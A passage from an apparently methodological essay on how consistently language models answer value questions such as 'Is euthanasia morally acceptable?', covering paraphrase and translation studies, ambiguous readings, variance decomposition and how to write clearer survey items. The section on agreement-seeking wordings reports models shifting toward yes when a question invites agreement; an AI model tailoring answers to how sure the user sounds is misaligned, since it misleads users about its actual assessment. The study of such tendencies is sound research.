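Alhetelah and Ahmad questioned five models at temperature zero and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither" as answers. The average consistency rate was about 90–91% for DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and lower for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

With five paraphrases, a rate of 91% means an average of 0.45 dissenting answers per question. Depending on how those answers are distributed, between 15% and 45% of the questions failed to get the same answer to all five paraphrases. A researcher who used only one wording could have reported a different answer to any of those questions.

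The consistency rate also rewards a model for giving the same answer to everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a model says yes to 90% of the original questions and 90% of the paraphrases, and no to the rest. Two unrelated sets of answers with those proportions would agree 82% of the time by chance. If the model's answers to the originals and paraphrases agree 88% of the time, kappa is only 0.33. For a model that says yes to half of each set, chance agreement is 50%, so an observed agreement of 83% gives a kappa of 0.66, twice the first model's despite the lower raw agreement.

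The actual results show a similar contrast, with kappa at 0.67 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.64 for both Gemini and DeepSeek, but only 0.31 for Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 also gave the same answer as each other on 92.9% of prompts, as one would expect if both repeated one answer for most of the questions. Claude matched the other models on only 33–48% of prompts, so a model can be consistent with itself while disagreeing with each of the others on most prompts.

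Alhetelah and Ahmad's experiment offers little support for their conclusion that alignment and reasoning design matter more than model size for consistency across paraphrases. The developers of Claude, Gemini and GPT-3.5 have not published those models' sizes, and the five models tested differ in many other ways.

### Wordings that invite agreement

The euthanasia question could also take the form "Euthanasia is morally acceptable, isn't it?" *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) tested four changes to yes-or-no questions: substituting a synonym, substituting an antonym, adding an expression that seeks agreement, and adding a stronger expression of that kind. Many of the open and commercial models became more likely to say yes when the question sought agreement. The models had particular trouble with antonyms, which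 reverse the answer a consistent model should give and so raise the problems of reversed questions discussed later.

An earlier version of the work, *Analyzing How Question Expressions Change the Answer Tendencies of Large Language Models* (2025), compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" before and after each change. Models that had completed only their initial training on text were already inconsistent. Showing a model a few worked examples before the question reduced the inconsistency. Takayama and colleagues later found that further training does not fully remove these tendencies.

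An agreement-seeking version of a question arguably isn't a paraphrase, because it reveals what the questioner believes. The words used to seek agreement also affect the answers. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested 106 models on statements with short tags added. For example, a user choosing between options might say "I should go with Luna, right?" or "I should go with Luna, maybe?" In the study's basic wording, 103 of the 106 models agreed more often with "maybe?" than with "right?", and the average gap was 27 points.

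One explanation is that "maybe" weakens the claim, so a yes commits the model to less. If that were the only reason for the gap, it should mostly disappear when "maybe" leaves the claim unchanged. The study approximated that case with a wording based on "Should I go with Luna?", where "maybe?" only makes the same question more tentative. The gap was still 21 points, which suggests that most of it comes from how sure the user sounds.

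Asking for agreement does not always increase it. In the basic wording, 35 models agreed significantly less with the "right?" version than with a neutral question. Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, agreed 32 points less with "right?" and 14 points more with "maybe?" These statements concern a user's choices, and answers to contested value questions might shift by different amounts. But the results give reason not to assume that every model tends to please the user in the same way.

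Negation makes a question's meaning even less clear. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a "don't you agree" version of its questions but treats it as ambiguous and does not predict which way a tendency to agree would push the answers. Researchers estimating wording variance should leave such versions out of the paraphrase set and study them separately.

### Opinion questions and factual questions

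If models were equally sensitive to wording on all questions, their inconsistency on contested ones would reveal little about values. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared three sets of questions that have correct answers with three sets of opinion or value questions, including the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. They applied seven kinds of change to each set and tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at temperature zero.

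Their measure is again the share of versions that received the most common answer. It averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinion questions. About four-fifths of that gap comes from changes to the layout, answer labels and option order, which a later section covers. Changes to the wording contribute much less.

| Change to the wording | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
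| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Reworded instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |

Kamal and colleagues suggest that having a correct answer keeps a model's responses stable, whereas in opinion questions small changes in wording can act as cues about how to respond. This is plausible, although near-synonyms had almost the same effect on both kinds of question.

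For their paraphrase category, Kamal and colleagues reworded the instruction to the model, for example from "Choose one option" to "Select the best answer", but left the survey question unchanged. The consistency of 0.888 therefore doesn't measure the effect of rewording the question itself, such as changing "tuition fees" to "financial burden". This may be one reason the result conflicts with that of aithos, whose *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* found that changes in wording and grammar were the largest driver of shifts in models' moral judgments.

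### Translation

Translation changes nearly every word of a question while trying to keep its meaning. Moore and colleagues translated their questions with GPT-4, keeping the country in question constant, and found that the large models were relatively consistent across languages. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) used human translations from an international survey, the European Values Study, in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

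Labat and colleagues first gave ten questions to more than 30 open models and kept the seven whose most common answer made up over 40% of their responses. Chance would give 20% on a five-point scale. These seven then answered 14 more questions. The researchers combined eight languages with every possible order of the answers, two kinds of answer label and three ways of ending the prompt, which made 5,760 prompts for each of the 24 questions.

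The most consistent model, Llama-3.1-70B, gave its most common answer in 59% of the prompts on average. That figure rises to 77% if "strongly agree" counts as the same answer as "agree", and likewise for disagreement. Its consistency varied widely between questions. When asked whether men should have priority over women for scarce jobs, the model mostly disagreed in all eight languages. When asked whether work should always come before spare time, it most often agreed in two languages, was neutral in three and disagreed in three.

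The researchers calculated how much knowing the language reduces uncertainty about an answer. On the simplified three-point scale, it removed between 17% and 33% of the total uncertainty, depending on the model. The effect was strongest for questions about work and family, such as whether people need a job to develop their talents and whether adult children have a duty to care for their parents. Answers about discrimination and environmental protection varied much less, and the models largely agreed on them. Labat and colleagues suggest that the training developers use to prevent harm may make answers to some value questions consistent without affecting others.

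It is unclear how much of the variation between languages is error. A translated question may have slightly different connotations. The language may also suggest which society the question is about, since a Norwegian question about a duty to society is presumably about Norway. A model that uses this information may reasonably give different answers. Two independent translations into each language would help separate these explanations. If answers differed as much within a language as between languages, the wording of the translations would be the likely cause.

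### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Three of these studies tested Llama models with 70 billion parameters and reached different conclusions about their consistency. Moore and colleagues found Llama 3 about as consistent as people, while Alhetelah and Ahmad placed it in their least stable group. Labat and colleagues ranked its successor, Llama 3.1, as the most consistent of more than 30 models, although it changed its answer in two-fifths of the prompts. Model size and date can explain little of this variation, so it must come mainly from the questions, how they were changed and how consistency was measured.

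Model size does matter when researchers compare a wider range of models. Moore and colleagues note that some of the earlier findings of inconsistency came from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and the seven models that Labat and colleagues kept all had at least seven billion. But the advantage of larger models depends on the measure. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was more consistent than the seven-billion version on the five-point scale (51% against 44%) but less consistent on the three-point scale (64% against 69%). The larger model changed less often in how strongly it agreed or disagreed, but more often between agreement, neutrality and disagreement.

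Most of the models are also old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest that Alhetelah and Ahmad tested, dates from early 2025. Their percentages describe those models and should not be applied to current ones. The best evidence in this area on current models comes from the study of tags.

The measures cannot be compared directly. A rate of 59% on a five-point scale and a rate of 91% on a yes-no-neither question have different chance levels, and the 59% also reflects changes in the order of the options. A researcher who plans to report one answer per question needs a measure based on the most common answer, which counts any change of that answer in full, even if the underlying probabilities hardly moved. A researcher who plans to report a level of support needs a measure based on probabilities, which changes only slightly when a small shift reverses the most common answer.

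The choice of questions can produce almost any average consistency score. A questionnaire full of items like the one about jobs for men would make the Llama model look steady, and one about work and leisure would make it look erratic. Researchers on the same study may also emphasise different results. In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), Diyi Yang describes the large models in the ValueConsistency study as "pretty consistent", which fits the average over all topics. Her co-author Jared Moore calls the models "incredibly inconsistent on controversial topics", which fits the scores for euthanasia.

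Researchers can test how much their result depends on questionable paraphrases by asking several people, who haven't seen the models' answers, to mark any version that a reasonable person might answer differently from the original. They can then calculate the consistency score with and without the marked versions. If most of the inconsistency disappears when the marked versions are removed, the models were probably responding to differences in meaning. If it remains, the wording itself is a more likely cause, unless the original question was already ambiguous.

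## Ambiguous questions and unsettled positions

Suppose a model says yes to "Is euthanasia morally acceptable?" in 61% of its replies. The model may interpret the question differently on different occasions. It may interpret it the same way every time but have no settled answer. Or its answer may depend on something irrelevant, such as which option comes first. The 61% figure is compatible with all three explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

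| Cause of the divided answer | What further testing would show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Several readings | Support is 95% when the question specifies one case and 10% when it specifies another | Ask about each case separately |
| No settled position | Replies stay divided, in every form, even when the question has only one plausible reading | Report the split, since rewording will not remove it |
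| Reaction to form | Support is 95% with "Yes" printed first and 27% with "No" printed first | Balance the forms and report the gap |

The causes can also occur together, so a researcher needs to estimate how much each one contributes.

### A mixture of readings

Imagine that in 60% of replies the model takes euthanasia to mean ending the life of a competent, dying adult who has asked for it, and that it supports this with a probability of 0.95. In the other 40% it takes the word to include acts without the patient's consent, and support is only 0.10. Overall support is then:

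> 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.61

The law of total variance applies here as it did to wordings, with readings in their place. The total variance is 0.61 × 0.39, or 0.238. The part that comes from the mixture of readings is:

> 0.60 × 0.40 × (0.95 − 0.10)² = 0.173

The remaining 0.065 is the average variance within a reading. Specifying one reading can remove only the 0.173 of variance between readings. The variance left is 0.0475 if the researcher chooses the dying adult's request and 0.09 if the researcher chooses the wider sense.

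This model has a strong tendency under each reading, so it would be wrong to describe it as moderately supportive of euthanasia. Collecting more replies would not help, because the form of the question never changes and all of the variance looks like sampling variance. A thousand replies would only give a very precise estimate of 0.61.

The same mixture can produce wording variance. If a paraphrase changes the shares of the two readings from 60–40 to 40–60, support falls to 0.44 and the majority reverses, even though the model's view of each act has not changed. Two models that agree about both acts could differ by the same amount because they tend to read the word differently.

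People's survey answers can depend a lot on the case they have in mind. *Developments in euthanasia practice in the Netherlands* reports results from a 2010 study that asked Dutch physicians and members of the public whether they agreed with euthanasia or physician-assisted suicide for particular patients.

| Patient | Physicians who agreed | Public who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer with severe pain | 77% | 65% |
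| Severe depression | 35% | 28% |
| Early dementia and anxiety about the future | 28% | 24% |
| Advanced dementia, with an advance directive | 33% | 85% |

A general question about euthanasia would have made physicians look more supportive than the public if everyone had thought of cancer, and far less supportive if everyone had thought of advanced dementia.

*Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order* reports an experiment in which the case described affected support more than the question's wording did. Mean support was 3.94 for physician-assisted suicide in terminal disease and 2.02 for assisted dying when the person is tired of life, a gap of 1.92 points. For the same case, switching between a question focused on the concept and one focused on the context changed the mean by at most 0.83 points.

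Even specialist terms can be ambiguous. *Examining assisted suicide and euthanasia through the lens of healthcare quality* notes that legal assisted dying in the United States means patients take the drug themselves, whereas the Canadian and Australian terms also cover euthanasia. A model trained on text from all three countries has no single usage to follow. Survey researchers sometimes notice such ambiguities only after the survey. The Croatian study *Attitudes about withholding or withdrawing life-prolonging treatment* acknowledges that its item on withdrawing treatment did not make clear that pain relief would continue.

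To test whether a mixture of readings explains a divided answer, a researcher can ask a clarified version of the question for each reading. Suppose support is 0.95 for one version, 0.10 for the other and 0.61 for the original. If a mixture explains the result, the first reading accounts for (0.61 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or 60%, of the original replies. Support for the original above 0.95 or below 0.10 would show that these two readings cannot fully explain the answers. Support between those values is weaker evidence for a mixture, because a model might weigh both cases in a single reply instead of choosing one. The researcher can also ask the model to describe the case it is assuming before it answers, though this request may change the answer.

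Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) generalize this test in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. They generate several clarifications of a question, have the model answer each one, and average the answers. One of their examples is "Who is the president of this country?", which the model can answer only once it knows the country. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no answer runs from 0 bits when the answer is certain to 1 bit when it is evenly split. Total entropy is the disagreement between clarified versions plus the average entropy within each. In the euthanasia example the total is 0.96 bits, and the readings account for about 63% of it, compared with 73% of the variance. The percentages differ because the two measures use different scales, so such shares are not directly comparable between studies that use different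 measures.

Hou and colleagues suggest that the entropy left after clarification may reflect what the model does not know, though they warn that this departs from the usual definition. Their suggestion fits questions that have a correct answer. On a contested value question, a model could know every relevant fact about a dying patient's request and still have no settled answer.

### Which readings a model recognises

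A survey question can be ambiguous to its author but have only one reading for the model. Tang, Tomov and colleagues illustrate this in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) with the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned only about the later film will answer Johansson every time. In their tests, larger and more capable models found more of the valid answers, but even the strongest found far fewer than all of them.

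They also define a valid clarification, which most earlier work had left vague. It must lead to a single answer, and that answer must correctly answer the original question. Asking who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film is clear but fails the second condition. Two clarifications that lead to the same answer count as equivalent.

This definition needs changing for contested value questions. No clarification gives "Should the law allow this?" a single correct answer, so a researcher can require only that the clarified question have a single reading. Treating clarifications as equivalent when their answers match would also hide real differences. A model might accept both a lethal injection and a drug that patients take themselves, but these are different acts, and another model might accept only one. The condition that a clarification stay faithful to the original question still applies. A question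 about helping a healthy person to die would be clear, but few people would call it a reading of "euthanasia".

Researchers cannot count on a model to point out that a question is ambiguous. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once without the detail that identified the subject. Without that detail, the models asked for clarification on 33.7% of prompts and answered the rest. Across both versions, three-quarters of wrong answers contained no hedging, and wrong answers to the incomplete questions did not reliably contain more hedging than wrong answers to the complete ones.

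According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely mention the ambiguity when they simply have to answer. They cannot mention it at all if a survey item demands a single letter. It therefore makes sense to ask a model what an item could mean in a separate request before the survey. The model may miss some readings and list others that it would never adopt when answering.

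### Clear questions about hard choices

A question with only one reading can still leave a respondent undecided. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) studied this with 1,367 moral scenarios, each offering two actions. They call 687 of them low-ambiguity because most of the three annotators for each scenario thought one action, such as stopping for a pedestrian, was clearly preferable. In the other 680, which they call high-ambiguity, both actions have drawbacks.

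In one high-ambiguity scenario, your terminally ill mother is in constant pain, wishes to end her life and asks you to help. You can assist or refuse. The scenario specifies who is asking, what condition she is in and what she wants, which is most of the information missing from the question "Is euthanasia morally acceptable?" Scherrer and colleagues call the scenario ambiguous because the choice is hard, even though the reader understands the situation. Some details remain open, such as whether assistance is legal where the family lives, so a refusal could reflect caution about the law as well as a moral view.

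They gave 28 models each scenario in six forms, which combined three question templates with both orders of the actions. At a temperature of one, they collected ten replies per form for the high-ambiguity scenarios and five for the low-ambiguity ones. They then calculated the average entropy of the replies within a form, which measures how uncertain a model is when the form stays fixed. They also calculated consistency across forms, which is one minus the average divergence of each form's answers from the overall average. When all forms have equal weight, the within-form entropy and the divergence add up to the total entropy, just as sampling variance and wording variance add up to the total variance.

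Six small models seemed uncertain even about low-ambiguity scenarios, and a simple average would have made them all look equally undecided. Measuring consistency across question forms separately from certainty within each form showed how they differed. Three early OpenAI models were quite certain within each form but changed their answer with the template or the order of the actions. Three small models from Google and the BigScience project were fairly consistent across forms but uncertain within them.

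Most of the 28 models were uncertain about the high-ambiguity scenarios, as Scherrer and colleagues expected. A few, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, mostly had clear preferences, equivalent on average to splits of about 80 to 20. Those two models, another from Anthropic and one from Google all favoured refusing to help the dying mother. The models are now far out of date, but the method of separating certainty from consistency is still useful.

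The method cannot distinguish multiple readings of a question from an unsettled position, because both raise the entropy within a form. The model in the euthanasia example would have an entropy of 0.96 bits in every form and perfect consistency, the same profile as a model that reads the question in only one way but has no settled position. Scherrer and colleagues interpret high within-form entropy as a sign that the question is ambiguous to the model, which covers both cases. They also recorded a support rate of 0.5 whenever a model gave no valid answer to a scenario in a form, so a model that always refuses looks like one that is evenly divided.

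### Questions that assume a human respondent

Pollsters write questions for people who live in a particular country, under a particular government, at the time of the survey. They can leave this context unstated because every respondent supplies it. A model has no country, government or personal past, so a question that is clear to a Kenyan or Canadian respondent may not refer to anything definite for a model. The model may assume that it is answering as an American, speak about countries in general, or switch between the two.

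Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, ran into this problem with GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues' set of questions from international surveys. He wanted questions that two or three models could debate, but many in the dataset made no sense for that purpose. One asks whether the respondent has travelled abroad in the past five years. Another asks how accurate it is to say that elected officials in "your country" care about ordinary people.

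Three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) classified each question as asking for an opinion or for a report of the respondent's experiences, habits or identity. Qian kept the questions that at least two models classified as asking for an opinion. He then removed any whose answer depended on an unnamed country or government, but kept those that named a country or concerned institutions in general. He didn't edit the wording or the answer options. He stopped at 60 questions and randomly selected 50 for the study.

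Qian published all 50, and several still depend on facts that a model would have to make up:

- Four ask how much confidence the respondent has in universities, churches, women's organisations or elections, without saying where. Confidence in elections surely depends on the country.
- One asks whether the respondent would object to neighbours who speak a different language. A model has no neighbours, and the question does not say which language theirs would differ from.
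- One begins by referring to the items that the respondent "mentioned as very important", which were answers to an earlier question that the model never received.
- One asks whether sanctions on Russia should change from what "they are now", and another calls Hillary Clinton a presidential candidate. The date of the original survey would settle what both mean, but the items do not include it.
- One asks whether suicide can be justified, on a ten-point scale, and leaves the circumstances as open as the euthanasia question does.

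The screening removed the most obvious mismatches, and the questions about general principles, such as whether university matters more for boys than for girls, work well. The remaining gaps may matter little in a study of debate. A researcher who wants to report a model's stance on each question would need to recheck the list by hand and either drop the items with gaps or supply what is missing.

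A different reading of a survey question can change a model's answer. In one of Qian's debates, a model switched to another option after its opponent pointed out how people ordinarily understand the question. Such switches were rare, and models chose the same option at the start and end of a debate in 92% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the group of models.

That stability is weaker evidence of settled positions than it seems. Qian could read the option probabilities of two open-weight models. Before the debate, when the input contained only the question, Qwen3.8-27B gave an average probability of 46% to the option it went on to defend. When the input also included its own initial answer, the average was 93%. For the other model, Inkling, the average rose from 78% to 99%. Part of the increase may be because the models reasoned before they chose an option but not when Qian read the probabilities.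 Still, a researcher who repeats a question within one conversation will probably measure a model's tendency to stick to what it has already written, so each repetition should be a separate request.

### Why people change their answers

People give divided answers too, and political scientists have argued for decades about the reason. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many citizens have no real opinion on major issues and answer more or less at random. He called such answers nonattitudes. Others replied that people have stable opinions that poor questions measure badly. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman later proposed that people hold several conflicting considerations on an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. Their account resembles a mixture of readings, except that the respondent understands the question the same way each time and the reasons for the answer vary, so clarifying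 the question would not remove the variation.

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, tested these explanations in 59 surveys. In most of them, respondents chose between two hypothetical candidates, answered several similar questions, and then received the first one again. In an earlier study with this design, none of 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a repeated question. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of respondents changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by coin flip. A panel study from 1948 gave a figure between 11% and 33%, so 75 years of work on questionnaires does not seem to have made answers more stable.

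If a respondent chooses one of two options with probability p, two of their answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). If everyone were equally consistent, a 23% rate of differing answers would mean that each person chose their usual option about 87% of the time. The model in the euthanasia example would contradict itself in 48% of answer pairs. Specifying that the question is about a dying adult's request would cut this to under 10%.

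Jenke and King do not attribute most of the instability to nonattitudes, where people answer without having a real opinion, or to badly written questions. They reject the first explanation mainly because earlier research finds that people have real preferences on many subjects and seldom change them without a reason. They tested the second directly by improving four items from the American National Election Study, with changes such as adding missing answer labels, replacing two questions with one shorter one, and splitting an item that asked two things at once. Instability rose slightly for two items and fell slightly more for the other two, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Giving respondents the same preceding question both times, to bring the same considerations to mind, also made almost no difference.

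Better wording can correct an average without making individual answers more stable. Jenke and King point out that the word "baby" in a question about abortion may push answers in the pro-life direction, but by about the same amount both times the question is asked. Their measure can also miss ambiguity, because someone who takes "euthanasia" to mean a lethal injection will probably take it that way again a few minutes later. The ambiguity then produces differences between people rather than changes within one person, so the four rewordings provide little evidence on whether clearer questions would make different people's answers more comparable.

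Their own explanation is that people are partly random by nature. In eight experiments, they told respondents the probability that a candidate was the better one for them, typically 75%, and asked them to vote several times. Always choosing that candidate gives the best expected result, but about half of the respondents spread their votes. This is good evidence that people do not always pick the option they have reason to think is better. It is weaker evidence about how much of the 23% comes from randomness, since some respondents may have spread their votes to hedge.

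Simpler questions had more stable answers. Among 11 widely used survey questions, instability ranged from almost zero for the respondent's gender to 53% for a long question about environmental regulation with a seven-point scale. Part of that range comes from the number of options, since two random answers on a seven-point scale differ 86% of the time, and part comes from comparing a personal fact with an opinion. Respondents who spent about two seconds on the candidate question were no more consistent than coin flips, and those who took ten seconds or more still changed their answer 22% of the time. Jenke and King recommend simpler questions based on this evidence, but they expect a good deal of instability to remain.

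Most of the human causes they identify, such as haste and worries about money or family, have no obvious counterpart in a language model. The randomness does have a counterpart in sampling, which the researcher controls through the temperature. Sampling at temperature one has the same mathematical form as the vote-spreading in the experiments, while temperature zero corresponds to a perfectly consistent voter.

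Jenke and King also had Claude simulate 1,500 respondents who matched their human sample in age, education, party and other characteristics. The simulated respondents changed their answers far less often than the people did, which Jenke and King attribute to language models' known tendency to give uniform output. Repeating an item and getting the same answer is therefore a poor check on its clarity, because a model may consistently read the item in a way the researcher didn't intend.

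## Adding definitions, conditions and context to a question

When a question has several readings, researchers usually add a definition, condition or piece of context to specify which one they mean. For example, "Is euthanasia morally acceptable?" might become "Is it morally acceptable for a doctor to give a lethal injection to a dying patient who asks for one?"

Adding detail to a question should remove the variance caused by different readings of it, but not the variance caused by an unsettled position or the form of the question. A fall in variance does not prove that the detail removed differences in reading, because anything that pushes support towards 0 or 1 lowers the sampling variance, including a slanted sentence. A detail that raises support from 0.61 to 0.95 cuts the variance from 0.238 to 0.0475, whether it clarified the question or argued for one side.

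### Six kinds of added detail

A definition specifies which acts a word covers. If one model applies "euthanasia" to switching off a ventilator and another does not, a definition makes their answers comparable. A definition can fail if its wording is slanted. For example, the same injection can be described as "ending a patient's suffering" or "killing a patient".

A model may also ignore the definition. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports an experiment that changed the meaning of a moral scenario by changing a few words. People rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two as largely equal. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, are old, and newer ones may do better. If adding a definition doesn't change the answer, the model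 either already read the question that way or ignored the definition. A researcher can find out which by substituting a definition that ought to change the answer, such as one that covers patients who never asked to die.

Naming an actor or a jurisdiction helps with items such as Qian's question about confidence in elections, where the model otherwise has to assume a country. It should especially reduce differences between answers in different languages, since each language may suggest a different country. However, a model asked what Irish law should allow may instead report what it does allow, or what Irish people think. In *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025), adding background information to questions about US government spending brought a small Llama model's predictions closer to the answers of American respondents. This is useful to researchers who want to simulate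 Americans, but those who want the model's own stance may get its prediction of American opinion instead.

A poll question gets some of its context from the rest of the questionnaire, so a researcher who uses the question alone may have to add that context. *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement* (2025) describes a trial in which GPT models commented on draft survey questions. One comment was that people might interpret a question differently in a survey about citizenship than in one about child health.

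Conditions limit a question to certain cases, such as patients who are mentally competent and close to death. Like definitions, they reduce variation in how the question is interpreted, but a long list of conditions makes the question about a rare case. A condition can also assume an answer to part of the dispute. For example, many opponents of legal euthanasia doubt that any safeguards can prevent abuse. If a question asks about legal euthanasia "with safeguards that prevent abuse", some will accept the premise and say yes, while others will reject it and say no. The researcher cannot tell whether the two groups disagree about euthanasia or only about the premise.

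Splitting a double question removes the variance caused when a respondent supports one half and opposes the other. "Should euthanasia be legal and publicly funded?" becomes one question about the law and another about funding. But support for the package cannot be calculated from the two separate results. If 70% of replies favour legalisation and 60% favour funding, the share favouring both could be from 30% to 60%.

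A question can name the trade-off by stating the main considerations on each side. For assisted dying, these might be relief for dying patients and the risk of pressure on vulnerable ones. Zaller and Feldman argued that people's answers depend on which considerations come to mind. If the same is true of language models, naming the considerations should make their answers more consistent, even when the question is unambiguous. However, each consideration is also an argument, so the researcher's choice of considerations can decide the result.

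Finally, a researcher can replace an abstract statement with a concrete case. This leaves less for the model to fill in, but a story adds incidental choices, such as who tells it. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured the effect of such choices by having four models judge who was at fault in 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather or adding an irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the 4–13% that changed when the models judged unedited stories again. Retelling a story in a plain first-person or third-person form changed 24.3%. The retold stories also dropped the forum's own vocabulary, so point of view may not explain the whole effect. Even so, a researcher who turns a question about euthanasia into a story should try more than one narrator.

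### The euthanasia question as four items

The four items below are untested illustrations. Each has the answers "Yes" and "No".

| Item | Text | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| A | "A mentally competent woman has a cancer that causes severe pain and will probably kill her within a month. She has repeatedly asked her doctor for a lethal injection, which the law allows. Is it morally acceptable for the doctor to give it?" | Moral approval of a voluntary death when the patient is already dying |
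| B | The same as A, except that her illness causes severe pain but will not shorten her life | Whether approval extends to patients who are not dying |
| C | The same as A, except that she can no longer make decisions and asked for the injection in a document that she signed two years ago, while competent | Whether an earlier request counts as much as a present one |
| D | "Should the law in Ireland allow doctors to give a lethal injection to mentally competent adults who are in severe pain, will probably die within a month and repeatedly ask for one?" | Support for a law |

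Items B and C each change one feature of A, so a researcher can attribute a difference in support to that feature. Stating that the law allows the injection removes one non-moral reason for saying no to A. Item D concerns a general rule as well as a legal question. A model could consistently accept A and reject D on the grounds that doctors would misapply the rule.

The broad question covered cases that these four items leave out, such as patients who take the drug themselves, families who make the request, and doctors who withdraw treatment. It also captured any reaction to the word "euthanasia", which none of the four items uses, and showed which case the model assumes when nobody specifies one. That default matters because people ask chat assistants short, general questions. A researcher who studies the answers users receive should keep the broad item alongside the narrow ones.

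Averaging the narrow items does not measure support for the broad one, because the average depends on which narrow items the researcher wrote. Suppose support is 0.95 for A, 0.60 for B, 0.35 for C and 0.80 for D, for an average of 0.675. Adding another item about a dying patient, also with support of 0.95, would raise the average to 0.73 without any change in the model. Reporting the four figures separately is better.

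Rewriting an item also breaks the comparison with earlier human surveys. A poll that asked people whether euthanasia is acceptable doesn't show how they would answer item C, so the researcher has to collect new answers from people or keep the original wording for that part of the study.

### Do clearer questions get steadier answers?

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad compared two wordings of one survey item. The original asks how important God is, but AceGPT sometimes refused to answer it, so they first ran the survey with a paraphrase about "the role of God". They then restored the original wording and recalculated the noise-to-signal ratio, which compares the noise in a model's answers with the spread between models.

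| Wording | Median ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "The role of God" | 1.45 | 7.31 |
| How important God is | 0.95 | 3.16 |

The item went from the least reliable of the ten to the sixth most reliable. This fits the idea that vague questions get noisier answers, because "role" could refer to a person's life, to society or to history, while "important" at least identifies what to rate. But this was one item, and the change restored an established wording instead of adding a detail. The ratio also falls if the models' answers merely move further apart from each other.

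Small changes to the text can also affect answers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) used between 6 and 20 paraphrases of each World Values Survey item and found that answers sometimes changed depending on whether "God" was capitalized. Comparing answers to just two wordings of an item therefore gives weak evidence about vagueness.

Nguyen and Ahmad warn that the paraphrase had hidden AceGPT's refusals, and that rewording for convenience can "relocate rather than resolve" the least reliable items. Their evidence for the second point is that abortion became the least reliable item once they restored the question about God. This evidence is weak because they calculate each item's ratio from the answers to that item alone, so restoring the God question can hardly have made the abortion item less reliable. Abortion moved to the bottom because its median of 1.38 lies between 0.95 and 1.45. Their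 warning about refusals is sound, though, and a researcher who rewrites an item to get more answers should report how often models refused the original.

A larger study appears to favour concrete questions. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) used two instruments to measure the same ten values, such as security and benevolence, in ten models. The first was the PVQ-40, a questionnaire in which respondents rate how much 40 short portraits of people resemble them. The second was a set of 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. In one question, a separated mother complains that her son's father will introduce the boy to his new partner without consulting her. The options include insisting on being consulted in future and proposing a meeting to clarify their agreement. Each of the four options represents a different value, and the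 researchers count how often a model chooses each value.

They wrote five versions of the instructions for each instrument. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation across versions divided by the mean) was 9.3% for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the scenarios.

The number of answers behind each score could produce most of this gap. In the scenario test, each value appears as an option in 6,000 questions. A respondent picking randomly among the four options would choose each value about 1,500 times, with a standard deviation of about 34, or a coefficient of variation of 2.2%. On the PVQ-40, each value has about four portraits, and the researchers ran each version ten times. Random ratings from 1 to 6 would give a coefficient of about 7.7% if the score averages those 40 ratings. The models were clearly not guessing, since their choices of values in the scenarios correlated almost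 perfectly with one another. But random guessing would produce nearly the same two coefficients, so the coefficients cannot show that a model answers an individual concrete question more consistently.

The questionnaire's instructions also differed between versions in ways that could reasonably change a rating. In one version, 3 means "A little like me" and 4 means "Somewhat like me". In another, 3 means "Somewhat aligned with my approach". For a portrait that is "somewhat" like the model, the rating should be 4 in the first version and 3 in the second.

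The correlation between questionnaire scores and scenario choices also averaged only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the 47 people who completed both instruments. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a gap between the values a respondent declares and those it acts on. The correlation could also be low because advice about a custody dispute depends on much besides values. Either way, a concrete case may not measure the same thing as the abstract item it replaces.

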